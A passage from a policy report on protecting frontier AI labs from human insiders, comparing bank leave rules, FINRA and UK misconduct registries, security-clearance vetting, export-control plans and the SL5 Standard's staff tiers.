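| Unapproved jobs on the cluster | Yes, if the replacement has to account for every job |
| Sabotage of a training run by repeated interference | Possibly, if the run improves when the interference stops |
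| Sabotage planted once, such as poisoned training data | No |
| A completed copy of the weights | No |
| An algorithmic insight in the employee's memory | No |

Repeated sabotage is the closest equivalent to lapping. An engineer who wants a training run to fail without attracting suspicion may have to adjust its settings each time colleagues repair it, or edit the test results to hide the damage. Both require access. But training runs also improve or deteriorate for innocent reasons, so a change during the engineer's absence would justify a closer look but would not by itself prove sabotage.

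Banks require two weeks of leave because that gives transactions time to clear. A lab can't simply adopt the same period, because it has to allow for the longest interval between runs of a scheduled program. For example, a script that runs on the first of each month won't run during an absence from the 5th to the 19th. The lab should either time the leave to include such dates or have the replacement review everything scheduled to run after the leave ends.

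AI agents create a new form of indirect access. An employee on leave can still act through an agent that follows instructions given before the leave began, much as an absent clerk can act through a colleague who carries out the clerk's orders. The lab should suspend the employee's agents or transfer them to the replacement, who should read their standing instructions first.

### The cost when few people can run a system

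Many employees at a bank can do a clerk's job, but perhaps two people at a lab can administer the storage that holds the weights. If each takes two weeks of mandatory leave, then for four weeks a year the other has nobody qualified to approve her changes, and dual control lapses. With three administrators, two remain during each absence, which is enough until one falls ill. A lab that wants to maintain both mandatory leave and dual control therefore needs about four administrators for each critical system.

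Training more people also creates a security risk, because every replacement with full privileges is another person who could copy the weights. The lab can limit this risk by choosing someone who already has comparable access on a different system and withdrawing the extra permissions when the regular operator returns.

Rotation is riskier when a lab needs to protect insights. A bank reveals little by moving a clerk from loans to deposits. But if a lab rotates four researchers through a project that needs only one, four people will know the method. A lab should therefore separate leave from rotation, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat them as a single measure. It can rotate administrators whose work doesn't reveal protected methods and keep researchers on secret projects in their positions.

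The people hardest to replace will have the best case for an exception, especially during a training run that lasts months, but the lab would learn the most from their absence. A manager outside the project should decide on exceptions, and should postpone the leave to a fixed date instead of cancelling it. The lab can use the delay to train a second person.

For a handful of administrators, leave is worth requiring well before a lab reaches the fourth level. Most of them take vacations anyway, so the added work is mainly arranging cover and suspending accounts properly. Zavoina (2021), writing for Oklahoma's bankers in *Vacations*, calls the word "vacation" misleading in this context, and a lab could get part of the benefit without sending anyone away. It could cancel an administrator's standing credentials without warning and have someone else investigate whatever stops working. This would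 find forgotten keys and undocumented programs, but the administrator would still be at work and could repair anything she wanted to hide.

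## Sharing records of misconduct between employers: the banking and securities registries

A bank that catches a clerk stealing may dismiss the clerk and say nothing more, because a prosecution attracts publicity and a frank reference can lead to a lawsuit. The clerk can then apply to another bank. American regulators try to prevent this. In banking, they keep out people with certain convictions and people a regulator has banned. In securities, they make every firm report why a broker left, and they let later employers and, to some extent, customers read the reason.

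### Banking: convictions and bans

According to the law firm Littler, Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act bars anyone convicted of a crime involving dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering from taking part in an insured bank's affairs, even indirectly, without the FDIC's prior written consent. The bar also covers anyone who avoided a conviction for such a crime by entering a pretrial diversion program. The penalties for knowing violations include a fine of $1 million a day.

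The section used to exclude many people with old or minor offenses. Congress loosened it in December 2022 with the Fair Hiring in Banking Act. The FDIC's *Fair Hiring in Banking Act* (2024), the final rule under that law, lists exemptions for certain older offenses, offenses committed at 21 or younger, and relatively minor ones. The FDIC's proposed rule, *Fair Hiring in Banking Act* (2023), explains that an offense can qualify as old after seven years. The seven-year exemption doesn't cover the most serious crimes against banks, such as bank fraud, for which the FDIC generally can't consent for at least ten years.

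The FDIC expects banks to make a reasonable inquiry into each applicant's history, and many send the applicant's fingerprints to the FBI. A fingerprint check can find a conviction under another name, but not a theft that the previous employer never reported to the police.

Regulators can also ban someone who has never faced a criminal charge. To issue a prohibition order, a regulator must show misconduct, a harmful result (such as a loss to the bank or a gain to the employee), and either personal dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The employee can demand a hearing and then appeal to a federal court, though many consent to the order instead. The ban covers every insured bank, and regulators publish it, so any bank can look up an applicant's name.

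Convictions and prohibition orders take time, and many dismissed employees never face either. In 2006 BITS, a consortium of 100 large financial institutions, launched a private database to cover such cases. American Banker (2007) reported that participants had to contribute the names of employees they dismissed for fraud or theft, whether or not they were prosecuted. Bank Systems & Technology reported that the list also included people who had compromised consumer information. People who felt wrongly accused could dispute their entries under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on background reports.

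### A broker's dismissal, step by step

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that Congress authorized to oversee brokers, runs a much more complete system. A firm that hires a broker submits the broker's fingerprints and files Form U4, which covers employment history and any past charges, complaints or dismissals over alleged misconduct. When the broker leaves, the firm files Form U5. Both forms go into the Central Registration Depository, a database that regulators and brokerage firms use. FINRA publishes part of each record on a free website, BrokerCheck.

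Suppose a firm dismisses a broker on March 1 because it believes he traded in a customer's account without permission. The firm has until March 31 to file the U5, and FINRA requires it to give him a copy at the same time. Because the firm discharged him, it must explain why in enough detail for a reasonable person to understand what happened, so "violated firm policy" is not enough. It wouldn't have to describe the circumstances if he had left voluntarily, as the law firm Bressler points out. If the firm later learns that the form was wrong or incomplete, it has another 30 days to correct it.

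FINRA doesn't check each explanation before it enters the database. In a disciplinary decision quoted by the lawyer Robert D. Mitchell, FINRA said it "cannot investigate the veracity of every detail" and must depend on its members to report accurately.

In April the broker applies to another firm. He has to disclose the dismissal on his new U4, and the firm has to review his old U5. A state regulator may question him before approving his registration, and FINRA may open its own investigation. Only a statutory disqualification would automatically bar him from the industry. It follows from events such as a felony conviction within the past ten years, a regulator's ban or a finding that he willfully broke securities law. A disqualified broker can return only if a firm applies on his behalf and FINRA agrees.

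An accusation may be enough to end a career. Employment lawyer Scott Matasar said in NPR's *Workers Say Wells Fargo Unfairly Scarred Their Careers* (2016) that some major banks refuse to hire anyone whose U5 even suggests a sales violation or unethical behavior.

If the broker thinks the entry is false, he can add a comment or ask his old firm to change the wording. If the firm refuses, he can take it to arbitration or claim defamation. Matasar put the legal fees at tens of thousands of dollars and said the broker faces a relatively high burden of proof. A legal privilege may also protect what the firm wrote on the form. New York's highest court held in 2007 that this privilege is absolute, so even a deliberate lie can't support a defamation claim there. Many other states protect only statements made without malice, and Bressler describes the law as still unsettled.

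### Wells Fargo and the whistleblowers

Wells Fargo agreed in September 2016 to pay $185 million in penalties because its employees had opened as many as two million accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Former employees then said that managers had pushed them out for objecting and damaged their records in the process.

NPR interviewed one of them, identified only as Jeremy. He had warned his manager and a district manager about fake accounts at his Los Angeles branch. In late 2008, he said, the bank told him to resign or face an investigation into whether he had opened such accounts himself. Jeremy, then 26, resigned. A bank in San Francisco nearly hired him, then stopped responding after a background check. He was out of work for six months before a manager at another bank took him outside and told him about his U5. According to the form, he had admitted to opening accounts without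 customers' permission, which he told NPR was untrue.

Under FINRA's rules, Jeremy should have received a copy of the form when the bank filed it. According to Financial Planning, FINRA later worried that other dismissed Wells Fargo brokers hadn't received their copies in time, and it opened a hotline for them.

Some entries were too vague to contest. A woman who had called the bank's ethics line said her U5 gave "failure to perform job duties" as the reason for her dismissal. Three U.S. senators (2016) cited her case in a letter to the bank's chief executive. They also suspected that the bank had reported too little about actual wrongdoers. It had dismissed about 5,300 people over the accounts, and just over 600 of them had been registered with its brokerage arm at some point. FINRA could match only 207 of those to dismissals for the conduct at issue. For the other 400 or so, the senators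 couldn't tell whether the bank had given a different reason or had filed no form.

Wells Fargo said it had "zero tolerance" for retaliation and was investigating, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016). These accounts don't establish how many forms were false, or whether anyone falsified them to punish whistleblowers. There is firmer evidence of other failings. In 2011 an arbitration panel ordered the bank to pay a former banker $500,000 after finding that it had wrongfully dismissed him and defamed him on his U5. In 2017 OSHA, the federal agency that handles many whistleblower complaints, found that whistleblowing had contributed to the dismissal of a manager who had been unable to find work in banking since 2010. It ordered the bank to reinstate him and pay him about $5.4 million. Wells Fargo contested the order, and the case was unrelated to the fake accounts, according to MPR News'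 *Wells Fargo will fight OSHA order to pay whistleblower $5.4 million* (2017).

A registry is especially open to abuse if the manager whom an employee has accused can supply the reason for that employee's dismissal.

### Do the records predict misconduct?

Brokers' records help predict who will offend. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used BrokerCheck to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. It counted six of FINRA's 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including criminal convictions, final regulatory actions and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award. By this definition, 7.28 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and 0.6 percent had a new entry in a given year.

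About half of the advisers who engaged in misconduct left their firms by the following year, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. But 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that paid less and employed more people with misconduct records. Firms that hired many advisers with such records were also less likely to dismiss them for new misconduct. Disclosure therefore moved many offenders to more tolerant employers but did not remove them from the industry.

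Of the advisers with a misconduct record, 27 percent had two or more entries, though the paper's abstract gives the share as roughly a third. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The share who offended again fell from 11 percent in the first year after an offense to about 4 percent in the fifth year and 1.5 percent in the ninth.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much misconduct a perfect registry could prevent. If 7.28 percent of advisers offend at five times the average rate, they commit about 36 percent of new misconduct. Even if every firm refused to employ anyone with a record, nearly two-thirds of new cases would remain, because people with clean records commit them. The share may be quite different for theft from an AI lab, because many of the registry entries concern the sale of unsuitable investments, an offense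 an adviser can repeat every week.

A dishonest employee may also influence others. Egan and colleagues found that advisers were more than twice as likely to engage in misconduct if their firm's executives had records of it, but lax firms may attract both dishonest executives and dishonest advisers. Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham tested the influence of colleagues more directly by studying mergers, which brought together advisers who hadn't chosen to work with each other. Advisers became more likely to commit misconduct when their new coworkers had a history of it. This strengthens the case for sharing records, since an offender hired unknowingly may lead coworkers to commit misconduct too.

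Brokers can ask arbitrators to expunge a complaint from the database. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found 6,660 such requests between 2007 and 2016, equal to about 12 percent of the allegations that customers and firms made. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers who won expungement were later 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct, which suggests that the arbitrators did not remove only baseless complaints.

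That comparison can't show whether expungement itself makes brokers behave worse. Honigsberg and Jacob therefore used a source of random variation: a computer randomly draws the list from which the parties choose an arbitrator, so some brokers get a more lenient list than others. In borderline cases, brokers who won expungement later had 0.31 more years with allegations than brokers who lost, and were 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firms. However, much of the increase in years with allegations came from further successful expungements, and some of those later allegations may have been baseless, as the arbitrators thought.

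Many hearings had no real opponent because the broker brought the claim against his own firm without naming the customer who complained. The industry calls these expungement-only cases. In InvestmentNews' *Securities lawyers call on Finra to halt expungement process*, lawyers for investors counted 59 of them in 2015 and 545 in 2018. Since FINRA tightened its rules in October 2023, expungement in such cases has required the unanimous agreement of three arbitrators. Honigsberg and Jacob would rather have regulators do more to verify allegations before posting them than rely on removing them later.

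### Britain's references and a voluntary database

British financial firms share misconduct records directly with each other. Since March 2017, banks and insurers have had to obtain a regulatory reference before appointing someone to a senior or sensitive post, and the Financial Conduct Authority extended the rule to most other financial firms in December 2019. The hiring firm contacts each employer from the past six years. A regulated employer must reply on a standard form, stating whether it disciplined the person for breaking conduct rules or found them unfit for the job. It must disclose serious misconduct however long ago it happened. If it discovers information within six years of the person's departure that would change the reference, it must send an update. It can't agree in a settlement to withhold any of this information.

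The public doesn't see these references, so an error does less damage than one on BrokerCheck. But the former employer still writes the account, and the employee may have to sue to correct it.

Cifas' Insider Threat Database is closer to the American banks' private list. Cifas, a nonprofit with nearly 800 member organizations in banking, retail, telecoms and other industries, lets members record dishonest conduct by staff and job applicants, including theft of commercial data. Cifas rules require a member to have reasonable grounds to believe the person committed or attempted the conduct, and to have told the person beforehand how it might use their data. Members decide for themselves what to do about a match.

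| Record | What leads to an entry | Who decides | Who can see it | How the person can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction under Section 19 | A conviction or diversion program | A court or prosecutor | Employers that run a criminal check | Appeal, or ask the FDIC for consent |
| Prohibition order | Proven misconduct, or the person's consent | A bank regulator | Anyone | A hearing, then a federal court |
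| Form U5 | Any departure of a registered broker | The former firm | Regulators and hiring firms; the public sees part | A comment, arbitration or a defamation claim |
| UK regulatory reference | A request from a hiring firm | The former firm | The hiring firm | A complaint to the former firm, or a lawsuit |
| Cifas database | Evidence of dishonest conduct | The employer that files it | Cifas members | A complaint to the employer, then to Cifas |

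### What a registry for frontier labs would look like

No lab, government or research group appears to have publicly proposed a termination registry for frontier AI labs. The nearest government equivalent is the record of security clearances, which covers few lab employees. The banking and securities registries suggest what a lab registry would need.

A registry for AI labs should cover only people who can do serious harm. They include researchers on protected projects and anyone who can copy model weights, change access rights, disable logs or edit the code that handles weights. The registry should also cover contractors and suppliers' engineers with the same access.

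An entry should require a finding that the person did at least one of the following:

- copied weights or protected code without permission
- deliberately passed a protected insight to an outsider
- sabotaged a model or a training run
- tampered with logs or access rights to hide any of these acts

The registry should exclude poor performance, ordinary carelessness, moves to a rival, complaints about safety and unresolved suspicions. If someone resigns during an investigation, the lab should have to finish it. Otherwise a thief could avoid an entry by resigning early, and a manager could threaten an investigation to get rid of a critic, as Jeremy said happened to him. The entry should name the act but not describe the stolen method, because that would reveal part of the secret to every other lab.

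The labs shouldn't hold the registry, since they compete for the people in it. A government agency could compel them to report, but officials would then have a list of AI researchers they might use for other purposes. An independent nonprofit that follows the Fair Credit Reporting Act would be better. People could see their own files, and the registry would normally have 30 days to investigate a dispute. The act's usual seven-year limit on adverse information doesn't cover jobs that pay $75,000 or more, which would include nearly every researcher. The registry would therefore need its own limit, and seven years would be reasonable, given how far the risk falls among financial advisers over that time.

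The accused person should be able to contest an entry before any other lab sees it. The lab would send them the draft entry and the evidence for it, and they would have two weeks to reply. A panel from outside the lab, including an engineer who can read access logs, would then decide whether the lab had proved its case. The lab should pay for the hearing, because someone who has just lost a job may not have tens of thousands of dollars for lawyers. If the employee had recently reported a safety or legal concern, the panel should also check whether anyone named in that complaint was involved in the accusation.

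### Would it be worth having?

A registry would help most when a lab catches an engineer copying weights but decides not to sue because a trial might expose its methods. Another lab could then hire the engineer and grant the same access without knowing about the copying. A registry could warn the second lab and prevent a large loss.

Such warnings would be rare. Suppose insiders commit 20 serious thefts at the participating labs in a decade. The labs detect ten, and three of those lead to public charges that any employer can find. Of the other seven people, three leave the field and four apply to another participating lab. The registry would then affect four hiring decisions. Nobody knows the real numbers, but each step from theft to job application reduces the total.

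A shared registry of misconduct would do nothing about first-time offenders, such as a trusted employee who begins to steal only after years in the job. A foreign intelligence service that wants to place someone in a lab will also choose a person with a clean record.

A false entry in a registry shared by AI labs would do more damage than a false U5. The active advisers studied by Egan and colleagues could choose among more than 4,000 firms, while a researcher who wants to work on the most capable models has only a handful of possible employers. If all of them read the same entry, it amounts to a blacklist, even if the registry was officially created for another purpose.

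Employers have also colluded in this labor market before. In 2010 the Justice Department accused six technology companies, including Google and Apple, of agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. Four of them later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims. A lab registry would give competitors another reason to discuss individual workers. Its rules would have to ban agreements about whom to hire and require each lab to decide for itself about any applicant listed in the registry.

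The lack of a licensing body may be the hardest obstacle. Brokerage firms file U5s because FINRA can fine them if they don't, and brokers can't avoid the system because they need to register to work. AI researchers need no license. A lab could decline to join the registry, or join and report nobody, and a dismissed researcher could move to a startup or foreign lab outside the registry.

The law could also discourage reporting. In California, where many frontier labs are based, a former employer may truthfully explain a dismissal when a prospective employer asks. Doing so unasked is prima facie evidence of a violation of the state's law against blacklisting. Posting entries for others to find would therefore carry a legal risk that answering a request would not.

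Labs could get most of the benefit by adopting something like the British reference. Before granting access to weights or protected projects, the hiring lab would ask the applicant's permission to contact every lab where they had worked in the past six years. It would then ask those labs whether they had made any of the findings listed above. Each former lab would answer in writing and send a copy to the applicant, who could dispute the answer before the hiring lab decided. California law protects such an answer from a defamation claim if the former employer has credible evidence and acts without malice.

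This would miss the same first-time offenders and depend just as much on honest answers. But it would need no central list, and two labs could start without waiting for the others. They would have to stop signing settlements that require silence about a theft.

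## Vetting people in proportion to their access

A reference from a past employer reveals only misconduct that someone has already found. Defense agencies also ask whether a person with a clean record has debts, habits or foreign ties that someone else could exploit. The agencies begin this vetting before granting access, continue it for as long as the access lasts, and vet people much more deeply for some posts than for others.

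### How a clearance works

An agency first assesses how much damage the holder of a post could do to national security. That assessment determines how closely investigators look at the applicant.

| Grade of post | Damage the holder could do | Usual clearance | Investigation | Traditional interval before the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncritical-sensitive | Significant or serious | Secret | Questionnaire, plus criminal, credit and other records | 10 years |
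| Critical-sensitive | Exceptionally grave | Top Secret | The same, plus interviews with the applicant, colleagues, neighbors and references | 5 years |
| Special-sensitive | Inestimable | Top Secret, with access to compartments | The same, plus a polygraph test at some agencies | 5 years |

People can't apply for a security clearance on their own. As RAND explains, the applicant's duties must require access to classified information, and a government agency must sponsor the application. Most AI researchers meet neither condition, because the government hasn't classified the model weights and insights they work with. Labs usually can't get their staff cleared, but they can copy the vetting method used for clearances.

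The applicant fills in the SF-86, a form of more than 100 pages on past homes, jobs, debts, drug use, travel and foreign contacts. Lying on it is a federal crime. Investigators check the answers, and an adjudicator then applies SEAD 4, a 2017 directive from the Director of National Intelligence. Its 13 guidelines cover subjects such as foreign influence, finances and the handling of protected information, and each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that ease it. For example, a large unpaid debt counts against an applicant, but less so if it came from a divorce or a medical emergency and the applicant is paying it off. The adjudicator also considers how recent and serious the conduct was and whether someone could use it to pressure the applicant. The adjudicator must refuse the application if doubt remains.

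Clearance vetting used to be weakest between investigations. The government reinvestigated people with Secret clearances every ten years, so if one was arrested at a random point in that cycle and didn't report it, the government would take five years, on average, to find out. Continuous vetting replaces the cycle with automated checks of criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. An analyst confirms that each alert concerns the right person and matters. The Defense Department had enrolled its whole cleared workforce by October 2021.

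At a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024), a senator recalled that as many as 750,000 security clearance investigations had once been waiting and that a Top Secret clearance had taken about two years. The backlog had since fallen to about 200,000, but the senator called the new computer system meant to support the reforms a disaster.

### What the checks missed in Snowden and Martin

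Edward Snowden worked for the CIA from 2006 to 2009 and then as a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA). A private company reinvestigated him for his clearance in 2011. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a government review had found the reinvestigation inadequate because the investigators hadn't properly checked his account of his CIA job and had learned little from anyone except his mother and his girlfriend. According to a 2016 report by the House Intelligence Committee, he began downloading NSA files in bulk in July 2012. He flew to Hong Kong about ten months later, in May 2013, and newspapers began publishing the documents in June. His next five-year review would have been due in 2016.

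Harold Martin worked for at least seven contractors between 1993 and 2016, with clearances up to Top Secret. He admitted taking government material home from the late 1990s until his arrest in August 2016. Reinvestigations every five years would have given investigators three or four chances to notice. Prosecutors put the seized digital material at about 50 terabytes, not all of it classified. That is about 100 times the size of the compressed trillion-parameter model that RAND's advice implies. Prosecutors never showed that he passed any of the material on, and in 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

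A more thorough investigation in 2011 might have raised doubts about Snowden, but it couldn't have found a theft he hadn't yet begun. Continuous vetting would have had trouble catching either man, because it draws on courts, banks and other outside records, and copying files at work leaves no trace there. Watching people in person has limits too. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, concedes that specialists struggle to identify valid signs that a person is becoming a risk.

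There is still a good case for vetting. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the ways a state could attack an AI company through its people. A financial check can identify someone who badly needs money. Questions about family can identify someone whom a foreign government could threaten through a relative, and calls to past employers can expose an invented career. Vetting therefore works best against outsiders looking for a way in. It does much less against a trusted employee who acts alone, like Snowden or Martin, so a lab needs dual control and monitoring for that case.

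### Technology control plans for foreign staff

The US government grants clearances almost exclusively to citizens, so defense firms and chipmakers need another procedure for foreign staff. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone other than a US citizen, permanent resident or refugee.

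Firms manage these exports with a technology control plan, a written procedure specifying which staff may access controlled technology and under what conditions. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in these plans. At a chipmaker, the plan for a newly hired foreign engineer might list the production steps she may work on, the doors her badge opens and the folders she can read. If her job requires a controlled recipe, the firm applies for a license in her name and keeps her away from the recipe until the government decides.

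A plan depends on the manager who carries it out. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, of export crimes that included giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from an Air Force drone project. The university's export control officer had warned him that the rules covered the work.

The separate rules for arms exports contain a useful test of individuals. Under Section 126.18, nationality alone doesn't bar an employee of an approved foreign company from defense technology. The company must either rely on a clearance from its own government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including China. Such contacts include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. An American lab can't use this exemption for its own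 foreign staff, but it can screen them for the same contacts.

An AI lab also has to log more than a chipmaker does. A chipmaker can record who opened which file, but an unreleased model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

### The directive and the letter of June 2026

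The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, directed defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies by October 3 to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships could include help with personnel vetting. The memorandum doesn't specify the checks or which jobs they would cover, and it gives companies no right to demand the checks.

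On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied to every nationality and to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. It came after another US company warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws, and it did not arise from any suspicion of the foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off worldwide.

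A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), followed on June 26. It exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. According to the German broadcaster DW, he did so after Anthropic accepted several conditions, including looking for security problems proactively. The order had kept Anthropic's foreign staff from Mythos 5 for 14 days and from Fable 5 for 18.

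The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Its published opinions had also held that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. Lutnick's withdrawal covered only the two models, so the department could issue a similar order to another lab. A technology control plan would show a lab at once which employees such an order affected and which systems they used, though it wouldn't help the lab sort its customers.

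### Nationality as a proxy for risk

The order treated a Canadian and a Russian alike, whatever their jobs. Just Security cites a report in The Information that some officials had considered going further and barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models altogether, until the industry objected.

A ban based on nationality is a crude response to real differences between countries. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to assist its intelligence services, and an engineer whose parents live there may find a request hard to refuse. But consider a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, 400 of them foreign persons, where three of the foreign employees and two of the Americans would pass secrets to a foreign state. Foreign staff in this lab are more than twice as likely as Americans to be spies, yet a ban would exclude 397 honest people to stop three spies. It would also miss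 the two American spies, just as it would have missed Snowden and Martin, who were both American citizens.

Labs would also lose some of their best researchers under a ban. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A ban would cover a smaller share, because the estimate includes naturalized citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) counts 219 people approved for H-1B work visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, though some may have since left or become permanent residents.

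Just Security argues that vetting should be based on contacts and conduct instead of nationality. That is a better basis, but a careless lab can turn it back into a test of nationality. A Chinese researcher who visits her parents every year and phones them every week has regular foreign travel and continuing contact with foreign nationals, as would almost anyone with family abroad. The reviewer has to ask what the contact involves, such as whether a relative works for the state, asks about the researcher's job or depends on her for money. American law also restricts hiring decisions based on citizenship or national origin. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

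### The SL5 Standard's five tiers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed public scheme for vetting a lab's staff. It is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that wants labs to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Under the standard, a lab gives every post one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure, and reviews these levels every year. The standard names roles only for the lowest and highest levels and leaves the exact boundaries to a companion document.

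| Tier | Who falls in it | Background checks | Monitoring | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Staff with ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Staff with somewhat more access | The same form | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Staff with access sensitive enough to require limits on outside ties | The same form | Closer than for SenL-2 | Report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs |
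| SenL-4 | Staff just below the custodians of the weights | The form, plus interviews with the person and references | Closer again | Acknowledge dual authorization, give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of their work in compartmented systems | Special custody rules, restrictions after leaving |

The checks differ less between tiers than proportional vetting would suggest. Every employee fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's form. A lab with 3,000 people in SenL-1 would have to repeat 2,000 of these checks a year, compared with about 18 for 20 custodians, so most of the effort would go to people who could do little harm.

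Another rule pushes people toward the top tier, SenL-5. The draft puts every terminal connected to the protected network inside a guarded area called a Red Zone. Only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A researcher who uses the network every day would therefore need either SenL-5 clearance or a constant escort. A lab would probably end up with far more SenL-5 staff than custodians, unless it created a separate permission that let people enter the Red Zone but gave them no power over the weights.

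The grading also gives too little weight to what people know. The draft counts research that could help a rival among the assets to protect, but it grades posts by access to models and infrastructure. The designer of a secret training method may never handle the model weights, and dual control can't stop her from repeating what she knows. Vetting therefore matters more for her than for many people with system access, and the lab should grade her post accordingly.

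In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues don't settle whether private vetting is enough against the most capable states. A lab can't search intelligence files, and an applicant who lies to it risks losing the job but usually not prosecution. They therefore also rely on dual authorization, and suggest that labs may need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws. They also don't settle how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices, whose records a lab may be unable to get.

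### Three posts at one lab

Three American citizens apply to the same lab, each with $60,000 of credit card debt and a brother who works at a state-owned bank in Shanghai. One would build product features, another would test unreleased models for weapons knowledge, and the third would run the storage system and could move raw model weights. Just Security proposes roughly three levels of vetting for such jobs, which the lab could apply as follows.

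| | Product engineer | Weapons-knowledge tester | Weights engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely act | Leaking product code or plans | Passing on dangerous answers from a model without full safeguards | Copying the whole model |
| Checks before access | Immigration status and government watchlists | The same, plus a review of foreign travel, contacts and financial ties | The same, plus a long questionnaire, interviews and the SEAD 4 factors |
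| Checks during access | Repeat the list check | Repeat the review when circumstances change | Continuous checks of records |
| The brother | The lab doesn't ask | The lab asks about their contact | The lab asks, and checks the answer with references |
| The debt | The lab doesn't ask | Relevant only if the money is owed abroad | The lab asks for the cause and a repayment plan |

The product engineer starts work at once because she reaches the models only through the interface customers use. The tester tells the lab that he speaks to his brother at New Year and that they have never discussed his work. The lab records this, gives him access, and logs everything he asks the model.

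Reviewing the weights engineer takes longer. Her debt came from a parent's illness and she has been paying it off for two years, both of which count in her favor under SEAD 4. But she sends her brother money every month and left this off the questionnaire. The omission worries the reviewer more than the payments do, because the lab depends on her to report later changes honestly. If she can explain it, the lab might start her on systems without weights and review the case after six months. If she can't, it should offer her a different job. If she gets the post, she will still need a second person's approval to copy a checkpoint.

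If the applicants were Chinese citizens, the product engineer's checks would stay the same. The tester's job would change, because the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals under the arms-export rules, and nobody can be sure beforehand that a model's answer won't fall under those rules. The lab would have to keep him away from tests designed to draw out weapons information, though he could do other work with the model. The lab would also have to find out whether the weights engineer's job exposed her to controlled technology and, if so, wait for a license.

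### California's consumer-report law

Many frontier labs are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits the deeper checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. These rights protect applicants from losing a job because of errors, but a report on possible ties to a foreign intelligence service would also show a real spy what the lab knew. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can stop companies from making such checks at all. The disclosure and permission rules don't apply once a lab suspects a particular employee of misconduct.

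A lab can avoid part of the problem by vetting people itself, because an in-house team isn't an outside reporting agency. California still generally requires employers to give applicants copies of the public records they collect. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes labs recruiting people with the right experience, but former intelligence officers lose their access to government files when they change jobs.

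Just Security suggests two other remedies. Federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation, which NSPM-11 might allow, or Congress could override the state's procedures for a few defined posts. The first remedy could leave an applicant with no way to answer a false accusation. A contractor's employee who is refused a clearance normally gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing. A lab applicant should have similar rights, even if only an independent reviewer can read the secret part of the file.

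Nevo proposes that two federal agencies design the screening and points to nuclear power as a precedent for changing employment law. Private companies run most American nuclear plants, and federal rules require them to vet anyone who may enter the protected areas alone. The operator checks the person's identity, work history, credit and character, sends fingerprints to the FBI and arranges a psychological assessment. Anyone the operator turns down can learn why and get an independent review of the decision. A similar law for the few lab employees who can move model weights would give labs some of the government's ability to investigate them without requiring them to apply for security clearances.

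## Countering recruitment: what a defense contractor's counterintelligence office does

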